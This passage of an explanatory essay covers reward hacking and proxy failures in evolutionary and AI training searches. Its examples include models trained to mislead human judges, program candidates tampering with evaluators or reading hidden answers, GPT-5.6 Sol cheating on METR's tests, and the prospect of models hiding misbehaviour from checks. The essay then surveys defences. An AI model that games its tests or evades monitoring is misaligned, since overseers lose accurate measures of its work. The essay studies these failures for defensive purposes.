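Written answers can mislead in a similar way. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models with human feedback and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. After the training, people accepted incorrect answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming problems. The models had become more convincing without becoming better at the tasks. Wen and colleagues could measure this because they had the correct answers, which the judges didn't see. If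 they had measured only the judges' approval, the training would have looked successful.

Replacing the person with a program doesn't necessarily help. Dharna and colleagues describe a system by Pourcel and colleagues in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second labelled the skills each puzzle required. The aim was a collection that covered every combination of skills. In one experiment, the first model began adding comments to its code that falsely described a simple puzzle as requiring several advanced skills. The second model repeated these descriptions in its labels, so the collection appeared much more varied than it was.

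Another system, Rainbow Teaming, used an evolutionary search to find prompts that would make a language model give unsafe responses. A separate classifier scored each response by how likely it was to be unsafe. The search found prompts that worked, but it also found strange text that made the classifier label safe responses as unsafe, and these failed attacks filled the archive.

An ordinary scoring program that checks appearances can have the same weakness. NetHack is a computer game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Earlier methods often failed, but their agent succeeded 40% of the time.

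When the researchers examined its games, they found that the agent stayed on the first level, killed a yellow mould and ate it. In NetHack, this makes the player hallucinate, and the appearance of every monster on the screen keeps changing at random. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. The scoring program checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the player, so it recorded a success.

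Earlier algorithms hadn't found this exploit in the same game with the same scoring rule. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that their agent, which had learned from a reward based on a language model's judgement of progress, found it because it explored more effectively. If they are right, a measure that has worked for years may fail when somebody applies a better search method, and its good record shows mainly that weaker methods didn't find the fault.

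### Evolutionary search with language models

Language models have also made the search for programs more effective. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, every candidate is a program, and a language model mutates high-scoring candidates by rewriting their code. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. The researchers describe its evaluator, the code that runs each program and scores the result, as the fitness function.

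They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited leaky checkers instead of solving the problem. Suppose a solution must be a function that is positive everywhere, and the evaluator tests it at 1,000 points. A function that dips below zero only between two of those points would pass. A mathematician could find the error by trying to prove that the function is positive, or by testing it on a finer grid.

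A program that can run arbitrary code can interfere with the evaluator. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that candidates had altered their input data and returned complex numbers where the evaluator expected ordinary ones. FunSearch also located the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match, which is nearly the same exploit as GenProg's deletion of files. Novikov thinks searches over executable code are particularly prone to such exploits because there are so many ways to interfere with the system that runs the code.

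More recent searches have had similar problems. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) used the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash to evolve algorithms for a cloud-scheduling task called CloudCast. When the researchers read the programs, they found that some tried to use the evaluator. One searched the running functions for names containing "sim", "eval" or "runner", and tried to call them to score its own attempts and keep the best. The search was supposed to do this from outside the program, and doing it inside doesn't produce a scheduling algorithm that works without the evaluator.

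Genuine programs scored at most about 0.01, while those with the exploit typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This cutoff may be good enough to clean up the results of one experiment, but it would also discard a real breakthrough and keep an exploit that scored 0.012.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two more exploits. A language model stores data about the text it has already processed, and an eviction policy decides which entries to keep when space is limited. The evaluator received the list of entries that each program kept but didn't check that its length matched the space available, so a program could score well by keeping too many entries without choosing which to discard. The researchers added the check, corrected the evolved programs and tested them again.

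The search software also had a rule about which part of a program the language model could edit, but it didn't always enforce the rule, and the standard prompt didn't mention it. In one long run, the final program contained an exploit that had appeared at step 1,264, so the researchers reported the program from step 1,073 instead. They admit that, with only one run, they can't tell whether the earlier program was just luck.

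Exploits are especially disruptive in an evolutionary search because high scorers become parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search almost meaningless. Its system, Vesper, uses a second AI agent to read the code of every candidate that passes evaluation, and excludes those that the agent flags. This can stop an exploit before it spreads. But selection then also favours candidates that the agent doesn't flag, so the survivors may include more and more exploits that it misses.

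### Deciding what a score means

After finding exploits, the observer still has to decide how to count them. METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI models, faced this decision in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time.

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The same runs gave very different results depending on how METR treated these attempts.

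| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Well beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The way an observer scores cheating attempts can greatly change the measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks, with 20 honest successes, 50 honest failures and 30 cheating attempts that pass the tests. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if it counts as success and about 29% if the observer discards those attempts. Because a 50% success rate defines the time horizon, the observer would place these tasks at the horizon if cheating counts as success and well beyond it under the other two rules.

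How to score attempts in which the model cheated depends on what the observer wants to know. Someone who needs the work done within the rules should count them as failures. For measuring what the model is capable of, this may be too harsh, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly. But discarding those attempts will make the model look more capable than it is if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do.

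METR also had too little evidence on long tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI had supplied those test results and had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

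METR's observers also point out that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The rate therefore depends partly on the test and doesn't measure how often the same model would cheat at other work.

### Checks

A designer can look for exploits from the first generation, before any result looks suspicious. For the light-seeking robot, four checks are easy enough to repeat throughout the run.

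| Check | With the light-seeking robot | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Watch behaviour as well as scores | Play back trials of the top scorers, with a few others for comparison | Anything the camera angle hides or the viewer doesn't understand |
| Keep a second measure out of selection | Fit a contact switch to the lamp and log how long the robot presses it | Errors that both measures share |
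| Change the test conditions | Move the lamp, switch it off or use another arena | An exploit that works in all of these conditions |
| Inspect sudden jumps | Examine the controllers when the top score rises sharply | An exploit that improves gradually |

Observers need to watch what agents do even when the scores look normal. In early experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, Jakob Foerster and his colleagues saw their agents' rewards rise and thought the agents were learning to fight. The scores didn't show that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the experiment controlled them, after which the game's own computer player took over and won the battles. The researchers discovered this when they looked at the games.

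The second measure should be closer to the result than the score is, but it doesn't have to be good enough to guide selection. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent scored about 20% more than human players on average by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same three targets. A record of whether the boat finished the race would have exposed this at once, although it would have given early agents very little to learn from. A signal inside the agent is a poor choice for this check, because semantic drift can change what it indicates as the behaviour changes.

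Changing the conditions shows what a solution depends on. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that distinguished perfectly between two frequencies, but it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on peculiarities of the chip he used. Whether this counts as an exploit depends on what the circuit is for. It may be fine if the designer needs one circuit for one room, but a manufacturer who wants to sell thousands would have to reject it. The light-seeking robot that circles the lamp at 40 centimetres would probably pass this check, since it can circle a lamp anywhere, but the contact switch would show that it never touches the lamp.

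A jump in score is worth investigating whether or not the score was expected to rise. In the Atari game Q*bert, an evolved agent raised the record from around 24,000 points to nearly a million. It had found a bug that made the platforms blink and the score climb rapidly without the game moving on to the next level. A perfect score is worth investigating too. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applied AlphaEvolve to algebraic geometry, describes the need to detect when a perfect score comes from a weak set of tests or a defect in the scoring.

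Unexpectedly slow progress can be informative too. When David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved controllers for a simulated robot arm, evolution once took five times as long as before. They watched the arm and found that a change to the simulator had disabled its main motor. The controllers had learned to turn the whole robot by whipping its elbow round.

No check settles every case, so it helps to combine them. *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems modified to make cheating possible, combines hidden tests, language models as judges, a detector for changes to the test files, and human review. *EvilGenie* reports that the best automated method depends on its purpose. Missing a few exploits that barely affect a result may be acceptable when the aim is to protect that result, but not when the aim is to study the exploits themselves, which requires finding them all.

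These checks become less reliable if an agent can tell when somebody is checking. Ofria's organisms responded only to a fixed set of inputs, but METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. METR found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to detect and report. METR says it could become more concerned if a future model shows much less misbehaviour, because that model may have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think ordinary testing before release can rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

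## Repairing the measure or selecting on something else

A designer who notices robot B circling the lamp will probably change the score so that it no longer rewards circling. Because B never stops moving, they might deduct points for any movement within 50 centimetres of the lamp. A few generations later, the highest-scoring robot stops 51 centimetres from the lamp. If it gets there in 10 seconds, as fast as B reached its circle, it scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.745 ≈ 0.72. Robot A, which goes all the way to the lamp, scored 0.70 before the change and now also loses points for its approach.

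### Patching the score

Lehman describes this cycle as the way researchers often deal with exploits in practice. An intuitive fitness function leads to behaviour that nobody expected but that makes sense in hindsight. The researcher changes the function to prevent it, and selection may then favour another exploit, which needs another patch. In a simulation, the cycle wastes little more than time. A robot that evolves in a real office physically carries out the behaviour each faulty function rewards, so each round could break something.

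*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that exploits were frequent and took a lot of effort to prevent. One program defined its own kind of list and redefined "length" for it. The AlphaEvolve team had identified many patterns that lead to exploits, and a second AI agent used this knowledge to criticise each experiment before the search began. The agent was good at spotting common exploits, but others still often emerged during the search.

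The deduction for moving near the lamp failed because it penalised only circling, and there were many other ways to score well without reaching the lamp. A patch is more likely to hold if it enforces the condition that the exploit broke. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, the program that kept too many cache entries had lost the step that cut its list down to size. A patch aimed at that step would have left other ways to return a long list, whereas the length check that the researchers added rules out all of them. They had no equally reliable check on the rule against editing locked code, and they failed to stop the later exploit.

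The candidate must also be unable to change the check. A length check is useless if the candidate can redefine length, as the AlphaEvolve program did. *Harmony Harness* (2026) evolves the software through which a language model works on a task, and protects the evaluator from that software. It copies the scoring files before every change, restores them afterwards, and tests each candidate in an isolated container with no network connection. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which gives advice on evolving computer systems with language models, recommends letting the model make small edits instead of rewriting whole programs, because this limits what the model can tamper with.

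These precautions can't help if the score measures the wrong thing. A perfectly secure evaluator would still have given robot B 0.77.

### Several objectives and several settings

The designer could also keep the closeness score and add a second one, such as the share of the trial that the robot spends touching the lamp. Robot A scores 0.70 for closeness and 0.40 for contact, while B scores 0.77 and 0. If the designer adds the two scores, A wins by 1.10 to 0.77, but B would win if the designer gave closeness enough weight.

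Multi-objective selection doesn't need the weights. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and selection favours the candidates that no other candidate dominates. A robot with 0.65 for closeness and 0.30 for contact loses its place because A beats it on both. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both survive. The exploit stays in the population, but it no longer drives out the robot that the observer wanted.

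Every objective is a proxy that selection can exploit. A candidate with the highest score on one objective always survives, however badly it does on the others, and the designer still has to choose between the survivors. Adding an objective can make a search easier by allowing progress when another objective has stalled, but it can also make the search harder.

*Harmony Harness* selects on several objectives and reports a variant with a perfect safety score on the tasks used in the search, but that score was an artefact. When the researchers ran an earlier system called DGM, they repeatedly found offspring with the search tasks' pattern of crashes hard-coded, which helps only on those tasks. *Harmony Harness* therefore gives little weight to its security score of 93.3 on the search tasks. It relies instead on scores of 86.7 and 66.7 on two sets of tasks not used in the search, and on a test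 with a different benchmark.

Varying the settings during selection is another way to make such shortcuts fail. In this invented example, the designer scores two robots by their light detectors in three arenas, and sunlight enters the first two through a window.

| Robot | Arena 1 | Arena 2 | Arena 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the lamp | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
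| Drives to the sunlight | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Selecting on the average score keeps the robot that drives to the sunlight, even though the designer included an arena that exposes it. Selecting on the lowest score keeps the other robot, but that score depends on a single trial, in which a good robot may just have been unlucky.

A consistency score compares the robot's behavior in different settings rather than its scores. If someone opens the curtains, the robot should take roughly the same path as before, but if someone moves the lamp, it should take a different one. The designer has to reward both, because a robot that never moves is perfectly consistent when the curtains open.

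The labyrinth experiment described earlier gives some support for varying the settings, since controllers that evolved among many different angles also did well in new labyrinths. But the designer chooses the settings, so the robot may still rely on anything the settings share. If every arena has the lamp against a wall, selection can't distinguish robots that find lamps from robots that follow walls until they bump into a lamp.

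### Evaluators that the search never sees

A designer can also hide some tests from the search and use them only to judge its results. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI agents improve control programs, splits its cases into three groups. The agent gets feedback only from the training cases. In each of 16 environments, a server then uses 16 hidden cases to choose the best saved program and another 32 to measure how good it is. The last group is necessary because the winner's score on those 16 hidden cases tends to be too high.

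*SpecBench* (2026) uses hidden tests to measure how often coding agents exploit their scores. The agent tries to improve a program's public score for speed, and a private score measures the program's speed on a larger hidden set of cases. *SpecBench* counts reward hacking if the public score improves and the private one doesn't. It also measures the gap between the two improvements, which catches partial failures. For example, a program that becomes 100% faster on the public cases and 10% faster on the private ones doesn't count as hacking, but it has a gap of 90 percentage points.

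This definition doesn't distinguish a deliberate trick from an honest improvement that happens to help only on the public cases. The distinction is important for understanding how the agent behaves, though it hardly matters to someone who just needs a faster program.

Hidden tests can show that a repair has failed without showing how to fix it. They also share any mistake in how the designer measures success, so hidden arenas scored with the same closeness formula would not reveal robot B's circling.

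### Selecting for difference

Researchers call a score deceptive when it correctly rates the finished behaviour but leads the search away from it. For example, a robot stuck behind a wall 30 centimetres from the lamp scores highly for closeness, and any step towards the way round lowers its score. Adding a penalty for being stuck requires the designer to know where robots get stuck.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search selects for novel behaviour and uses the goal only to decide when to stop. The designer chooses a description of behaviour, such as the point where a robot ends its trial. The program compares each robot's end point with those in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared. A robot's novelty is the average distance to its nearest neighbours, say the closest 15. The most novel robots become parents, and any whose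 novelty exceeds a threshold join the archive.

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with ordinary selection for closeness to the goal in two simulated mazes. Both methods solved the easier maze in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and ordinary selection about 56,000. The harder maze had dead ends that led close to the goal.

| Selection in the harder maze | Runs that solved it, out of 40 |
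|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 3 |
| At random | 4 |
| Novelty of the end point | 39 |
| Novelty of the closeness score | 11 |

Selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than chance. Selecting for novelty worked because once many robots had ended in the dead ends, ending there again earned little reward, so the population spread into the rest of the maze.

The last row shows how much depends on the description of behaviour. If two robots finish equally far from the goal in opposite corners, a description based only on distance to the goal treats them as identical, and selection may discard the one that was on the right route. The arena matters too. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could find endless new places to stop outside the maze, and novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for ordinary selection.

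The observer therefore still decides which differences count. Novelty search also does not select for improvements to a solution it has already found, unless they make the behaviour look new.

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, combine difference with performance in an algorithm called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a performance measure and some features of interest, then divides the possible combinations of features into cells. For robot bodies, the measure could be speed and the features height and weight. The algorithm works as follows:

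1. Generate some random candidates, measure their performance and features, and put each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its candidate.
3. Measure the copy. Put it in its cell if the cell is empty or if it performs better than the current occupant.
4. Repeat from step 2 until time runs out or the map is good enough.

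A tall, heavy robot competes only with other tall, heavy robots, so a fast design of one kind can't displace all the others. Some cells may stay empty, either because no such robot is possible or because the search didn't find one.

For the light-seeking robots, the designer could use average closeness as the performance measure and divide the map by how far each robot moves in the last 30 seconds. Robot B would occupy a cell for robots that keep moving and robot A the cell for robots that have stopped, so the designer would see both even though B scores higher. This makes an exploit easier to notice only if the map's features separate it from the intended behaviour. Within each cell, selection still uses the original proxy.

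*Gaining Insight into Quality Diversity* (Auerbach, Iacca and Floreano, 2016) shows that a deceptive score can also distort the evaluation of these methods. They ran 1,440 maze experiments and rated each search by the range of good solutions it found. When they added up the best closeness score in every cell, robots stuck in a dead end near the goal added a lot to the total. When they counted only the cells with a robot that had reached the goal, the ranking of the algorithms changed. They also found that a search could do better when it used a different description of behaviour from the one used to judge its results. They consider the need to choose a description in advance a serious limitation.

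### Asking a person

If the designer can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it, a person can choose the parents directly. In interactive evolution, the program shows someone a few candidates and breeds the next set from the ones they like. This also helps with deception. People once bred a picture of a skull by choosing images that interested them. When a program selected for resemblance to the finished skull, the results were poor even after 30,000 generations, because the pictures that had led to the skull didn't look like one.

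Having a person judge the candidates requires a lot of their attention. A run of 100 generations with 80 robots produces 8,000 trials, and watching them all at 100 seconds each would take 222 hours. Lehman notes that the work becomes monotonous and exhausting. Researchers have tried to divide it among many people, or to train a model that predicts a person's choices so that the person needs to judge only some of the candidates.

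The system that trained the robotic claw in the last section used such a model. The usual method gives each clip a score s and assumes that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)).

If the scores are equal, the probability of choosing clip 1 is 50%. If clip 1 is ahead by 1 point, it is about 73%, and if it is ahead by 3, about 95%. The program adjusts the model until its scores predict the recorded choices as well as possible, then uses the scores as the reward. Watching a thousand pairs of 5-second clips takes less than three hours.

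The learned score approximates the person's choices, which themselves only approximate what the person wants. People can reward only what they can see. In Lehman's example, a person judges a cleaning robot by glancing at the room, so the robot could earn approval by hiding the mess under a rug. A slower inspection would be more accurate but take more effort, so Lehman suggests combining easy measures with occasional demanding ones. The designer also has to keep collecting new comparisons as the behaviour changes.

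### Replacing the person with language models

Using language models as judges costs less than using people, who also get bored. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) uses them to guide evolution towards goals that people can describe in words but can't compute, such as qualities that depend on human taste. But selection can also favour candidates that exploit flaws in a language model's judgement.

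Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model on grade-school mathematics without using the correct answers. After each answer, they asked an evaluator model "Is the answer correct?" and used the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the reward. At first this worked almost as well as training with the correct answers, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When they continued training much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. By then the solutions were full of empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

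Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the judgements of four evaluators from different model families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, because the trained model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why more evaluators may not help. Averaging reduces errors that differ between evaluators but leaves the errors they share. If there are J equally noisy evaluators and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, together they are worth

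J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, four evaluators are worth 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of them is worth more than 2.

Searching over more candidates can cancel this advantage. When a system picks the best of K candidates, Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on how far the winner's score overstates its quality grows with √log K. The limit assumes that errors don't have heavy tails, and it ignores any constant bias. For one evaluator and 100 candidates, it is about 3.0 standard deviations of that evaluator's error, compared with about 3.4 in the same units for the four correlated evaluators and 10,000 candidates.

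Agreement between the evaluators doesn't show that they are right. If they all overrate an answer by 2 points, their scores look the same as if the answer were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish the two cases, so the designer needs an outside measure of quality or a further assumption. Random errors in that outside measure look like errors shared by all the evaluators. The designer can correct for this with a second outside measure whose errors are independent, preferably of a different kind, such as an exact checker alongside a separate judge.

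Rentschler and Roberts's last remedy, which fits this analysis, was to show the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the questions. Accuracy stayed stable during long training when they did this for 10% of the questions, and it declined only slightly when they did it for 1%. This is encouraging because designers can often verify a few cases. But a correct answer to a mathematics problem is an unusually good outside measure, and the result may not carry over to essays or robots, for which somebody has to judge what counts as correct.

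### Scores that change with the candidates

When every candidate scores well on a fixed measure, the designer can make them compete and specify only what counts as winning.

Andrew Nelson's 2003 dissertation, *Competitive Relative Performance and Fitness Selection for Evolutionary Robotics*, describes teams of robots evolved to play capture the flag. Nelson gave evolution some guidance at first and then selected on the results of games, a combination later suggested in the survey of fitness functions that Nelson led. The controllers were large for the field, with at least 150 inputs from processed video and around 5,000 connection strengths.

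Competition removes the fixed standard of progress. If two populations improve at the same rate, each still wins half its games, and the same is true if both get worse. They can also cycle through the same strategies. A defensive strategy might beat an aggressive one, lose to a sneaky one, and succeed again after the aggressive strategy has beaten the sneaky one. In other cases, both populations settle for mediocre play, or one gets so far ahead that the other never wins and selection on the losing population stops working.

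Nelson therefore tested the evolved robots against a fixed, hand-written controller after evolution. In tournaments of 240 games, the evolved controllers won a modest majority in a difficult maze. Nelson also tested controllers saved at different points in the run against the same opponent, and played earlier generations against the final one. These tests can detect a population that cycles through strategies without improving, but the hand-written controller is a proxy too, because a team could learn to beat its relatives and the test opponent without being good against anyone else.

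A program can also revise the score itself. *EvoNav* (2026) uses a language model to write reward functions for robot navigation as short Python programs. The model modifies them, combines the strengths of different ones and occasionally starts afresh. A series of three tests selects the better functions, and the model receives the raw measurements, so it can identify which part of a function needs work. This automates much of the patching cycle. However, those measurements now determine which reward functions survive, so the designer has to choose them as carefully as the original score. If average closeness were one of them, the search might well produce a reward function that still rewards circling the lamp.

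### A remedy for each fault of the light-seeking robot

| Fault | Remedy | Proxy that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The robot circles the lamp or parks nearby | Score contact with the lamp | The contact switch |
| The robot drives to sunlight | Vary the arenas and select on the lowest score | The arenas the designer thought of |
| The robot gets stuck behind a wall | Use novelty search or MAP-Elites | The chosen description of behaviour |
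| The robot startles people, but nobody can define how | Learn a score from human comparisons | What people notice in the clips |
| Every robot passes the test | Make robots compete for one place at the lamp | Success against these particular opponents |

Robot B's circling has a known cause, so the designer can repair the score without asking people to compare clips or changing how selection works. They could use

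M = 0.2 × average closeness + 0.8 × contact,

where contact is the share of the last 30 seconds that the robot spends pressing a switch on the lamp. Robot A now scores 0.94, B scores 0.15, and the robot that parks at 51 centimetres scores 0.14. Without touching the lamp during those 30 seconds, no robot can score more than 0.2. The closeness term still gives selection something to work with in the first generations, when few robots reach the lamp.

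This patch isn't enough if the arena has a wall. A robot stuck behind the wall at 30 centimetres scores 0.17, and one that has started going round it may score less. The designer could run MAP-Elites with the robot's end point as the feature until some robots get past the wall, and then select on the new score.

Once the designer selects on the contact switch, it is no longer an independent check, so they need another one. Someone could watch the top scorers from several angles and might see a robot pushing the lamp around the arena with the switch pressed the whole time. The designer could deduct points for moving the lamp, but bolting the lamp to the floor would be simpler.
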